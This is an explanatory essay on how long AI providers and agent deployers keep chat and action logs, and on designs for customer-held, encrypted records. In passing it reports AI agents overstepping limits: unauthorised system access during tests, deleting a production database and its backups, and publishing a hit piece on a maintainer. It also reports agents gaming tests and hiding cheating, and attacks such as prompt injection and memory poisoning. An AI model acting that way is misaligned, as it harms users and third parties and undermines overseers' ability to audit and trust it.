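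Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more detailed cases of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals stole a business's API key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A 30-day store would have held the full record of that activity. But stored text may not have been what exposed it, because a victim's complaint or an unusual bill can also reveal a stolen key. The cases also involved Anthropic's older Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and just one, a case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), involved Fable or Mythos, the only models that the June rule covers. Anthropic points to the newer models' safeguards, but those models had also been available for a much shorter time.

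Distillation is the clearest example of how abuse can spread across accounts. CyberScoop reported that the largest campaign Anthropic has measured peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Any one of those exchanges could pass for an ordinary question. Anthropic attributes the campaign to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. But fraudulent accounts would seldom qualify for zero data retention, so Anthropic would probably have had these records without the new rule.

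A mistake by Anthropic gives a better argument for keeping records. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company ran its human-feedback contractors' traffic without the filters that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people took part in some 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from logging what they would have flagged. Because Anthropic still had transcripts, it could run a new classifier over them. The classifier flagged 62 transcripts that did not come from deliberate safety testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. Under a strict 30-day limit, it could have checked only the last of the eleven months.

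Stored records are also useless until somebody examines them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company already had the transcripts but found the incidents only when it scanned about 141,000 of them. It now aims to build a system by January 2027 that investigates attacks across many users with little or no human involvement, beginning with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. Until such a system works, Anthropic will store a lot of text without getting any warning from it.

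### Thirty days and other purposes

A period long enough to detect misuse may be far too short to explain an agent's failure. Best-of-N jailbreaking can be over in an afternoon, and the stolen key was in use for three weeks. But a fourth incident in Anthropic's security tests happened in January, and the company did not find it until August. The customer rule did not apply to the company's own test transcripts, but under that rule the record would normally have been deleted in February.

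Keeping logs for a month is more useful when the damage is obvious. The risk report describes an agent that deleted a large number of jobs on one of Anthropic's sensitive computing clusters, which alerted staff. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because nobody had logged its activity. Even a short-lived log would probably have settled the question.

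A provider with a 30-day retention period always holds the latest month of its customers' prompts, which a thief could steal or a court could demand. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* confirms that the company processes data requests from law enforcement agencies and governments. A court can also extend the retention period. In the *New York Times* copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said that the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never held their data. A business that accepts 30-day retention gives up that protection.

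## The case for lasting logs of what agents do

Some researchers want companies to routinely log what agents do and, in riskier settings, to keep the logs for much longer than a month. This view is compatible with letting ordinary chats disappear, because it depends on the difference between giving an answer and taking an action.

If ChatGPT gives the woman in the earlier example bad advice about her heart medicine, she can still check it with a pharmacist. But an agent might cancel the wrong appointment, and the clinic could give her place to someone else before she notices. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls logging "especially critical in the context of agents", since investigators have to reconstruct a chain of decisions and actions, not just one output.

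An agent can also finish a chain of actions before anyone looks. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, along with all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage that also affected PocketOS's customers, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor. When nobody can watch an agent closely enough to intervene, a record is the only way to follow its steps. A log would not have prevented this deletion, although a required confirmation might have.

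Notebookcheck's *AI coding agent rips through startup's entire production database in 9 seconds* reports that the agent afterwards "admitted" to breaking every safety rule it had been given, but this is weak evidence of what went wrong. An agent asked to explain itself generates a new answer from whatever text it still has available, so its confession may be plausible but wrong about the cause. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, similarly treats a log as only self-report if the agent can rewrite it afterwards, however detailed it is.

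Agents can also harm people who never used them. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python library Matplotlib, rejected code submitted by an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent searched through his past contributions and published an article accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. Shambaugh had no chat history to consult and at first did not know who ran the agent. The programmer Simon Willison thought an agent might do this on its own, but noted that its owner could easily have prompted it to (Willison, 2026). The owner's instructions would have been strong evidence either way. Unlike a user's chats, which are mostly evidence about the user's own affairs, the records an agent's owner can delete may include evidence that somebody else needs.

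### Tracing the cause

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out which records investigators need. They borrow from aviation, where investigators look past a pilot's mistake to the training, supervision and working conditions behind it. For agents, they divide the possible causes into:

- **System factors**, which come from how the developer built the agent. They include its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that connects the model to users and tools.
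- **Contextual factors**, which come from the particular job, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool, more access than the task requires, or a web page with false or malicious text.
- **Cognitive errors**, which are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible course or carry it out. The term describes behaviour and does not assume that agents think as people do.

Suppose the woman's agent pays the wrong clinic invoice. The scaffolding may have cut off the part of the page that marked the invoice as already paid. The clinic's site may have listed two invoices under the same date. Or the agent may have had the right information and still picked the wrong invoice. Her bank statement would look the same in each case, but the developer would need to fix the scaffolding in the first, the clinic would need to fix its site in the second, and the third might call for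 changes to the model.

Ezell and colleagues match records to the causes they can help identify. In simplified form:

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and scaffolding logs | Yes | | |
| User's prompts, web pages and other outside material | | Yes | |
| The model's reasoning, answers and actions, with times and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
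| System documentation, change logs and code | Yes | | |
| Exact settings, and access to the same model version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool versions, permissions, state and errors | | Yes | |

Several of these records describe the product rather than its users, so a developer could keep every change log for ten years without storing anything users typed. Public accounts of EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, included neither these internal details nor the activity logs, so they could not show exactly why the assistant complied with an attacker's email.

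The table links the user's prompts only to contextual factors, which seems to understate their value. One of the paper's examples of a cognitive error is misunderstanding a user's request, and an investigator could hardly identify that error without reading the request. Keeping the agent's actions but discarding the conversation would therefore make such errors hard to diagnose.

### How long to keep it

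Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs by default, from both the model and the agent's other components, along with times, location data and anonymised identifiers for the user and session. Developers could keep these records for a limited initial period and extend it if an investigation needed more time. They don't specify how long that period should be, but recommend practices similar to Anthropic's 30-day default, with longer storage for detected violations.

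They would allow longer retention where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, even before anyone reports one. Their examples are agents that help with financial decisions, can use someone's accounts to make purchases, or view dangerous content such as material about weapons. An agent that pays the woman's clinic bill would qualify, but one that only finds her a low-salt recipe probably would not. The rule makes sense for investigators, but it would often keep the most revealing sessions on file longest.

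They also suggest restricting which customers can have zero data retention. They accept that incidents involving those customers may be impossible to investigate fully, but think strict eligibility rules could reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse.

Keeping logs for a month is not long enough to investigate some attacks on agents. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what reports of such attacks should contain. They warn that even the six-month minimum in the European Union's AI Act may expire before anyone recognises a gradual compromise. For example, an attacker could plant a false payment address in an agent's memory in January, and the agent might not use it until August. If the January logs had been deleted by then, the log of the payment would show only that the agent had correctly followed its own notes.

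### What a good log contains

Because of attacks like this, Pustozerova and colleagues add memory reads and writes to the list of records. They also want records of the chain of delegation (who or what started a task and which agents passed it on) and of the identity the agent used for each tool call. The identity matters because an agent borrowing an employee's access can do different things from one with its own account. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a standard from OWASP, a software-security organisation, that adds who approved an action and the action's time, parameters and outcome.

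Put together, these recommendations might produce the following entry for the woman's payment. The details are invented:

| Field | Entry | What it could help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time and task | 14:02:11, task 318 | Which other steps belonged to the same job |
| Tool | Payment tool, version 2.4 | Whether a recent update caused the error |
| Arguments | Clinic, invoice 5521, $60 | Whether the agent requested the wrong payment |
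| Identity and permission | Patient's account; may pay approved invoices | Whether the agent exceeded its authority |
| Delegation | Patient to assistant to payment agent | Where the instruction began |
| Approval | Patient, 14:01:58, $60 | Whether she agreed to this amount |
| Result | Paid, with receipt number | Whether the money moved |
| Memory change | Clinic saved as payee | Whether this step could affect later payments |

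Failed and refused actions need entries too. If the log contained only completed payments, an investigator would not see that the agent had tried three other accounts first.

Pustozerova and colleagues want much more than this. They would in effect keep a full transcript, with all messages, all reasoning and as much as possible of what the model read, because an attacker's text may be gone after the incident. Their list even includes authentication tokens, the codes that let an agent into other services. Keeping working tokens in a log for months would be reckless, and a log can record which token an agent used without containing the token itself.

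According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most existing agents write their logs to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite, so even a detailed record needs protection against tampering.

### What a final result can hide

Tests of agents provide some of the best evidence that logs reveal important failures. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a score shows whether an agent reached the expected result but not how. Their examples include agents that found the answers to cybersecurity exercises in online write-ups, and coding agents that copied a fix from a later version of the same project. In customer-service tests, some agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

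They examined one test, τ-Bench Airline, in detail. In it, an agent has to help a simulated customer change or cancel flights while following the airline's policy. The score estimates how likely an agent is to complete the same task correctly five times in a row. The average across 13 models was 20.8%.

The logs showed that much of the failure came from the test. Twenty-five of its 50 tasks had faults: nine had expected answers that broke the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing those tasks raised the average to 40.0%.

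The score would have roughly doubled whether or not the removed tasks were faulty, because they made up half the test and agents almost never passed them. The two averages imply a pass rate below 2% on those tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues had begun by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed. The important finding is that the tasks were faulty. A separate review by a team at Amazon supports it, and the two reviews agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks.

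The logs also revealed a difference between two agents with roughly equal overall scores. The researchers examined 13 of the sound tasks in which the simulated customer pressed for something the policy forbade. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Both models are old now and 13 tasks is a small sample, but the difference would have mattered to an airline choosing between them.

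A business that counts only completed bookings and closed complaints could miss the same problem in its own agent. Still, these results are a stronger argument for keeping test logs than for keeping customers' logs. The customers in τ-Bench were simulated, so storing their conversations forever would invade nobody's privacy. A business could learn a good deal from real customers' logs by examining a sample and then deleting it.

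Someone also has to interpret the logs. Kirgis and colleagues used two AI models to identify faulty tasks, and the models flagged 35 and 33 tasks, compared with 25 in the researchers' manual review. The models caught nearly all the faulty tasks but raised a fair number of false alarms, so somebody still had to read the transcripts.

### What deployers' tools record

Microsoft and Amazon sell many of the tools that organisations use to run agents. Their documentation describes products and gives a vendor's advice, but it does not establish how long anyone needs to keep a log.

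Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* covers an agent that investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems and automatically logs nine types of event, including tool calls, handovers between agents, and human approvals or rejections of proposed actions. Records of tool calls include the arguments and results. Among the details logged for each call to the model, the documentation lists the model's name and the amount of text going in and out, but not the text itself. Incident records also show whether the agent worked autonomously or under review, which could settle a common dispute after an accident.

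The audit log for Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, is closer to a record of access. According to Microsoft, it records the user, when and where the interaction took place, and which files or emails Copilot consulted. It can also flag a suspected prompt injection in one of those files. The properties Microsoft lists for the log identify messages by number and do not include their text. Microsoft keeps these logs for 180 days by default.

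Microsoft says organisations control the prompts and answers through separate retention policies. It also says that customers of Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, cannot stop the collection of administrative activity but can prevent message text from being retained. So, at least in these products, an organisation can keep its audit trail for a different length of time than it keeps what people typed.

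Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends different periods for different purposes. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* advises:

| Type of log | Purpose | Suggested period |
|---|---|---|
| Debug | Development | 7–14 days |
| Operational | Investigating incidents and recent trends | 30–90 days |
| Compliance | Audits and legal discovery | 1–7 years, depending on the rules that apply |

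Under these periods, an operational log would have expired before Anthropic discovered its January security-test incident. A compliance log would have survived, but it would have contained only what the company had chosen to record. AWS's suggested fields include the agent's identity, the type of operation, the reason for the decision and the outcome, so its audit trail would give investigators some explanation as well as a list of actions.

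AWS also advises removing personal information before a log is stored. This protects users but conflicts with the complete records that Ezell and colleagues want. If an agent confused two patients with the same surname, a filter that removed names and dates of birth might delete the evidence of the mistake. Replacing each patient's details with a consistent code would keep the two patients distinct in the log, as long as the filter recognised them as different people.

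### Cost, theft and surveillance

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. AWS warns that logs without a retention limit become expensive to store and hard to search, and Ezell and colleagues agree that developers have to weigh storage costs. But full transcripts, especially those with screenshots, take up much of the space. A bank could set a retention limit of one month for the pages its agent read and several years for a short entry on each payment the agent made.

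Reading the logs costs money too. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that having leading models read million-token transcripts repeatedly can be prohibitively expensive, but argue that an evaluator needs only a few passes over a small set of logs, and that these passes often reveal more than further tests would. Searching every customer's transcripts for a rare failure would cost much more.

A large store of transcripts also attracts thieves. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that anonymised identifiers offer limited protection, because attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from such data. Logs on individual computers are also at risk. Cisco Talos, a security research group, studied how attackers use AI partly by reading the prompt logs that tools such as Claude Code leave on the machines where they run. A thief who broke into an honest programmer's computer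 could read the same kind of file.

A company that keeps logs can reduce the risk by encrypting them, limiting access, deleting the text sooner than the action entries, and not copying everything into incident reports. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish between the evidence a company preserves and the part it discloses, partly because an attacker might cause an incident to get a rival's secrets into the resulting report. Even with these precautions, a stored transcript is less safe than a deleted one. For an agent that only summarises documents, the extra evidence may not be worth the risk.

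Worker surveillance is a harder problem. Even without the text of a conversation, Copilot's audit log can show an employer that someone used the assistant at 11 p.m. and which files it opened. A file name like "grievance draft" would reveal a lot. Giving an agent its own account would keep some of its routine activity out of an employee's record, but an approval entry must name the person who approved the action to establish who was responsible. An employer can restrict who may search the logs and promise to use them only after incidents, but workers would depend on the employer to keep that promise, much as chatbot users depend on the provider.

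Keeping a model's written reasoning can be valuable. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning revealed a plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. But they acknowledge that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, and they cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour.

Investigators can treat the agent's reasoning as a lead and test it against the actions. If the agent wrote that it was paying invoice 5521, they can compare this with the payment request and the bank's record. They can't check its stated reason for choosing that invoice in the same way. Reasoning can also repeat almost anything the user said, including the woman's symptoms, so it is poorly suited to being stored for several years unless an investigation is already under way.

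Even complete logs at one provider may cover only part of what an agent did. The owner of the agent MJ Rathbun eventually came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment, as Shambaugh recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent had switched between models from several companies, so none of them had a full record of its activity, and longer retention by any one company would have preserved only that company's part. The owner then deleted the virtual machine it ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

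## The case for keeping records outside the provider's hands

MJ Rathbun's owner controlled the machine that held the evidence, and so could delete it even though other people needed it. Banks, hospitals and law firms want the same control over their own records, usually for better reasons. Many already monitor their staff and would welcome a record of what an AI system did, but they object to an AI company holding it.

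Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Scott DePasquale, who heads the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk. The group's members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks, and eight members worked out what a bank would need before running the most capable models. DePasquale's list begins with "who holds the data, who holds the keys", then covers what automated review can see and when, if ever, a person may look.

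An organisation can settle each of these separately. Suppose the clinic in the earlier example builds its own assistant on a leading model. It could store the transcripts in its own cloud account, keep the encryption key, and let the AI company's software search the transcripts for signs of misuse while allowing only its own staff to open them. An investigator would have a record to examine, but a thief who broke into the AI company's storage would not find it. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced systems like this in late summer 2026, after Anthropic's 30-day rule had deterred many regulated businesses.

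### What holding the key achieves

Cloud services usually encrypt stored data in two layers. A data key encrypts a batch of records, and a master key encrypts the data key. The customer controls the master key through a separate key service. To read a record, software must first send a request to the key service to decrypt the data key. The customer decides which software may make these requests, can see a log of them, and can withdraw permission later.

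Encrypting records with a key the customer controls protects only the stored copy. The text is still readable while a model is answering and whenever monitoring software opens the record. The customer can also destroy the key, which makes every record encrypted with it unreadable to everyone and, for an investigator, effectively deleted.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. If the clinic used it together with zero data retention, the process would run roughly like this:

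1. The clinic's software sends the woman's question to OpenAI, where automatic filters check that request by itself, as they already did.
2. OpenAI returns the answer and keeps no copy. The question and answer stay in storage that the clinic controls.
3. Automated systems examine related interactions together. They look for repeated probing of the safeguards, for example, or for an agent that carries on after someone has told it to stop.
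4. If they find a pattern, OpenAI receives a signal that gives the category of activity and its severity, without any of the text.
5. The clinic receives the full alert and can investigate it using its own records.
6. OpenAI decides from the signal whether to act against the account. The clinic can choose to share the text if it wants to appeal.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information from earlier activity. "Zero data retention" therefore has a narrower meaning here than it used to, with the customer having to retain the text because OpenAI doesn't.

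The preview also described a version in which OpenAI would store the content on its own machines, encrypted with keys the customer controls. This appears to be what OpenAI's developer documentation now calls Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly "Eyes Off". It is less attractive than the preview suggested, because OpenAI had presented it as an option, but according to the documentation, customers get it when OpenAI withdraws zero retention for a model and keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure instead. No person reviews those logs unless the law requires it.

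The documentation does not state who holds the keys to these logs, and refers readers to Appendix A of the project's technical white paper. If only the customer can unlock the logs, OpenAI's staff cannot read them without the customer's help, but if OpenAI can unlock them too, the customer is relying on the company's promise not to look.

Private Retention may also leave an incomplete record. OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review, which is enough to look for some kinds of abuse but might not include the session an investigator needs. A separate arrangement, Safety Retention, lets OpenAI's staff read content its classifiers have flagged when the company considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI does not offer either arrangement, or zero retention, for its ready-made agent service.

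### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced on 1 September, stores the customer's prompts and Claude's answers in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's keys, access rules and audit logs. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the data has arrived. Anthropic's automated systems then analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or activity that suggests a stolen key.

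When the software finds something, it creates a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can collect from its own storage or feed into the software it already uses to gather alerts. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to go back to the transcripts to find out what happened. Pogorelec gives the example of an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Someone reading only one session might have seen just a fragment of the operation.

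When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own managed service, Amazon or Google runs the safeguards, and the data never leaves that company's environment. This keeps the records away from Anthropic, but the customer still has to trust a large technology company.

Customers also have to check which parts they have switched on, because customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review were each opt-in in the September design. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storing, reading, writing and moving the data.

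The required retention period is less clear. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that customers could store the data under their own retention policies, whereas *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reported that the 30-day requirement would remain. Both would be right if 30 days is a minimum. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic had not disclosed the length of the rolling window, which determines how far apart an attacker would have to space an attack's steps to avoid detection.

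The two companies' arrangements compare as follows:

| | OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI, Private Retention | Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all options on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Customer | OpenAI | Customer, in its cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | Customer | Customer in the August preview; not stated in the current documentation | Customer |
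| What the provider's staff may read | Nothing, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse | The same, plus anything the law requires them to review | Nothing |
| What the provider learns from an alert | Category and severity | Category and severity | Not stated in the September announcement |
| What the customer receives | Full alert | Full alert | Safety Case without prompts or responses |
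| Status in late 2026 | In the documentation; needs OpenAI's approval | In the documentation; OpenAI can impose it after notice | Public beta for eligible organisations |

Anthropic's public beta began in late November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Support for Microsoft's Foundry platform was not yet available. Anthropic's *API and data retention* now lists the system beside "Legacy ZDR", a label that suggests the company expects the new system to outlast the old one. OpenAI tested its version with early customers including Microsoft and Databricks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

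A week before Anthropic's announcement, Gogia had described Anthropic and OpenAI as opposites. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case records and the vendor to keep the alert. Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's position, and perhaps past it, because its alerts go straight to the customer.

### The software still reads everything

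A promise that no employee can see the data is weaker than a promise that the company's systems can't see it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* stresses this difference and points out that software the AI company wrote has to unlock the text to scan it, wherever the text is stored. At the time, neither company had disclosed its exact criteria for unsafe activity or published an independent audit of its design.

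The customer's key log offers only limited reassurance. It might show that the monitoring software opened the clinic's transcripts at 2 a.m., as it does every night, but not whether the software was searching for cyberattacks or, after an update, had started searching for patients who mentioned suing an AI company.

Running the monitor in a trusted execution environment, as Meta does with the model behind Incognito Chat, could help, because the customer's key service could then release the key only to a version of the software that outsiders had examined. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that encryption and this kind of hardware check can support strong safeguards without routine human access. The approach also gives customers more to verify than a written policy does. Tetali leads OpenAI's Private Stack team and so has an interest in the approach, but acknowledges that appeals,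 incidents and software updates remain difficult. Updates are a problem because attackers change their methods quickly, so a provider will want to change its detectors quickly too, and each new version needs checking again.

Even without sealed hardware, keeping the records outside the provider's systems means that its reviewers can't browse a month of the clinic's conversations, and a thief who copies the provider's stored logs doesn't get those conversations.

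### When the customer is the problem

These systems probably work best against stolen keys. The customer wants to find the thief, so it makes sense to alert them. A key to the model doesn't normally open the company's log storage, so the thief can't easily remove the evidence.

But Help Net Security observes that the customer's security staff now have to review the alerts. A large bank has people to do this overnight, whereas a clinic with a part-time IT contractor probably does not. Anthropic's own reviewers might have protected the clinic better, even though it was reluctant to give them access.

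A dishonest customer is a much harder case. If a company uses an agent to talk pensioners out of their savings, the alert goes to the people running the fraud, who learn that they have been detected and can delete the transcripts or destroy the key. OpenAI's design has an advantage because OpenAI receives the category and severity of the flag and can cut the company off without reading the transcripts. Anthropic's September announcement describes flags going directly to customers and mentions no signal to Anthropic. Anthropic's filters would still check each request on arrival, but records were stored in the first place because such filters have limits.

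An intruder who takes over a customer's whole cloud account can damage the evidence as much as a dishonest owner can. Some cloud storage can lock a file so that nobody, including the account's administrator, can delete it before a set date. Neither company's announcement mentions requiring such a lock. A provider could also keep a short digital fingerprint of each record without keeping the text. The provider could then detect any later change to the record, but could not recover a record the customer had deleted.

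Acting on a label alone also creates problems for honest customers. A hospital's security team might set off a severe cyber alert by testing its own systems. If OpenAI suspended the account, the hospital could appeal, but its most convincing evidence would be the text it had worked to keep from OpenAI.

People harmed by a customer's agent can't see the records under either scheme. If the customer holds the logs, an attacked organisation would have to learn whose account the attacker had used, then persuade or sue that customer. A provider that can read its logs may find the names of other targets and warn them, whereas OpenAI would know only that a customer had triggered a certain kind of alert. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* adds that neither company had addressed whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs held on a customer's servers.

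Gogia told CBINEWS that Private Safety Processing is a way of detecting abuse and that OpenAI does not present it as a forensic record. The customer now has to do the investigating. That is reasonable for a bank, which has investigators and a regulator watching it, but it works poorly when the customer has neither or has something to hide.

### What a consumer version would need

Neither scheme covers the woman when she uses an assistant on her own phone. According to The Next Web, zero retention never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and Private Safety Processing does not change their settings. Anthropic likewise offers its new safeguards to organisations, not consumer subscribers.

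A consumer version would have to store a user's records somewhere, such as on her phone or in a personal cloud account, encrypted with a key she controlled. People lose phones and forget passwords far more often than banks lose master keys, so she would need a way to recover the key, and whoever held the spare might be able to read her chats. The monitoring software would also need access to her history when her phone was off.

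The alerts are harder to adapt to personal accounts. A business can investigate an alert about an employee because the investigator and the suspect are different people. If a man were planning an attack from his own account, an alert to the account holder would go to the suspect. The provider would have to act on the signal alone, and an innocent person who lost an account that way would have no security department to argue their case.

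These schemes monitor for misuse by a customer or a thief, or for an agent exceeding its instructions. They weren't built for consumers like the woman with dizziness, who is more likely to need proof that the assistant gave her bad advice, when the company may not have kept any record of it.

### How message franking works

Encrypted messaging has a similar problem, and cryptographers have a solution. Suppose a stranger sends Bob a threat in an app whose operator cannot read messages. Bob can report it, but the operator has no original to compare with his report, so it can't tell whether he made the threat up. Message franking lets Bob prove what he received. Facebook introduced it in 2016 for the encrypted "secret conversations" in Messenger.

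It uses two mathematical tools. A commitment function, H, turns a message and a random number into a short tag. Nobody can feasibly find a different message that produces the same tag, and the tag reveals nothing useful about the message to someone who lacks the random number. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a stamp that only somebody with a particular secret key can make or check. In simplified form:

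1. The sender's app chooses a random number *r* and computes a tag for the message *m*: *c* = H(*r*, *m*).
2. It encrypts *m* and *r* together and attaches *c* to the outside, where the operator can see it.
3. The operator uses its secret key *K* to compute a stamp, *s* = MAC(*K*; *c*, sender, recipient, time), and passes everything on.
4. Bob's app decrypts the message and computes the tag again. If the result differs from *c*, the app rejects the message, so a sender cannot attach a false tag.
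5. If Bob reports the threat, his app sends *m*, *r*, *c*, *s* and the delivery details to the operator, which repeats both calculations.

If both results match, the operator knows that this sender sent Bob exactly those words at that time. The operator has to store only *K*, not the message, the tag or the stamp.

The details are easy to get wrong. In 2018, cryptographers showed that a sender could craft a Messenger attachment that the recipient would see but that would not appear in the recipient's abuse report. Facebook then fixed the flaw.

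### A signed receipt for an AI's answer

A similar method could let users prove what an AI told them. This extrapolates from messaging, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic includes such a method in the schemes described above.

An AI chat is in one respect the simpler case, because the provider's own server produces the answer and can sign it. It could use a digital signature, which anybody can check with a public key, instead of a stamp that only the operator can check. After each exchange, the server would send the phone the random number *r* and a receipt:

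receipt = Sign(H(*r*, question, answer), model version, time, fingerprint of the previous receipt)

It would then discard the text. In a system like Incognito Chat, the signing key could stay inside the sealed part of the server. A signature would also make WhatsApp's optional report on Private Processing more convincing to someone who didn't trust the phone.

Suppose the woman asks whether her heart medicine could explain her dizziness, and the assistant tells her to stop taking it at once. She saves the exchange and its receipt. Two days later she is in hospital, and the provider, which has no copy, suspects that hers has been altered. Her lawyer enters the question, the answer and *r* into a checking program, which recomputes the tag and verifies the signature. The tag would not match if she had changed even one word. If both checks pass, the provider can hardly deny the answer unless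 it claims that someone stole its signing key.

The link to the previous receipt stops her from quietly leaving out an earlier turn, such as one in which she asked the assistant to play a careless doctor. It doesn't reveal missing later turns, so she could end the record just before a correction the assistant made five minutes later, unless the system also issued a closing receipt for the whole chat.

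A valid receipt would establish what the assistant said, but not why it said it or whether she followed the advice. It would help only people who hold one, and the pensioners in the fraud example would have no receipts for what the company told its agent. The company would be unlikely to volunteer its own. Providers have little commercial reason to offer receipts, since each one could be used as evidence against them.

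The user would have to save the receipt and the text together before the chat disappeared, and if she died, her family might never find the file. An app could save everything automatically for a month, but then her phone would hold the chat history she was trying to avoid by using a disappearing chat.

Somebody could also force her to show it. If a controlling partner finds a screenshot, she can at least say it is fake, but she could not credibly say that about a signed receipt. A stamp like Messenger's would be safer in this respect, because only the provider, or a regulator with access to the key, could check it. The partner could still read the conversation, but could not use the stamp to prove to anyone else that it was real.

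## Do disappearing chats protect people, or only reassure them?

A partner who picks up the woman's phone, a reviewer at the AI company, a thief and a judge would each look for her question about the heart medicine in a different place. A chat can be gone from one of those places and intact in another. What she gains depends on which of these people worries her and on which kind of disappearing chat she uses:

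| Who wants to read it | Chat that leaves the screen while the company keeps it | ChatGPT's temporary chat | Meta's Incognito Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who picks up the phone later | Finds only her screenshots, if any | Finds only her screenshots, if any | Finds only her screenshots, if any |
| The company | Can read it | Can read it, and may keep a copy for up to 30 days | Should be unable to read it, if the system works as Meta promises |
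| A thief in the company's servers | Can take every chat | Can take about the last month | Finds no stored chats |
| A court | Can demand every chat | Can demand what is left, and order the company to stop deleting | Gets no chats from the company, which has none |
| A buyer of the company | Gets every chat | Gets about the last month | Gets no old chats |

All three hide the chat from someone who picks up the phone later, which is the only protection most users can check for themselves. The chat list looks empty whatever the company has kept, so users can feel equally safe with all three, even though the first protects them only from people in their own home or office.

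How much a thief, court or buyer can get depends largely on how long the company keeps chats. Suppose the woman has used an assistant about equally often for three years. Someone who copies the company's store once gets 1,095 days of her chats if the company keeps everything, but only 30 days, or under 3%, if it deletes each chat after a month. Deletion protects her less against a thief who stays in the system for a year and copies each month's chats before they expire. And if she has just fallen ill, the chats she most wants to keep private may be from the latest month.

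### Less guarded when it won't last

This arithmetic assumes that people type the same things whether or not a chat will vanish. Research on Snapchat and similar apps suggests they might not.

Bin Xu and colleagues at Cornell interviewed 25 Snapchat users and found that the app's default deletion made people less self-conscious and encouraged playful, everyday talk. Users generally saw taking a screenshot as breaking the rules, but close friends accepted it, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell researchers study Snapchat's appeal* (2016). *Ephemerality in Social Media*, a later study of time limits on WeChat posts, reviews similar research and adds that people value not accumulating embarrassing material. These benefits are real even if nobody tries to steal the messages. But interviews can't establish how much more people reveal because of deletion.

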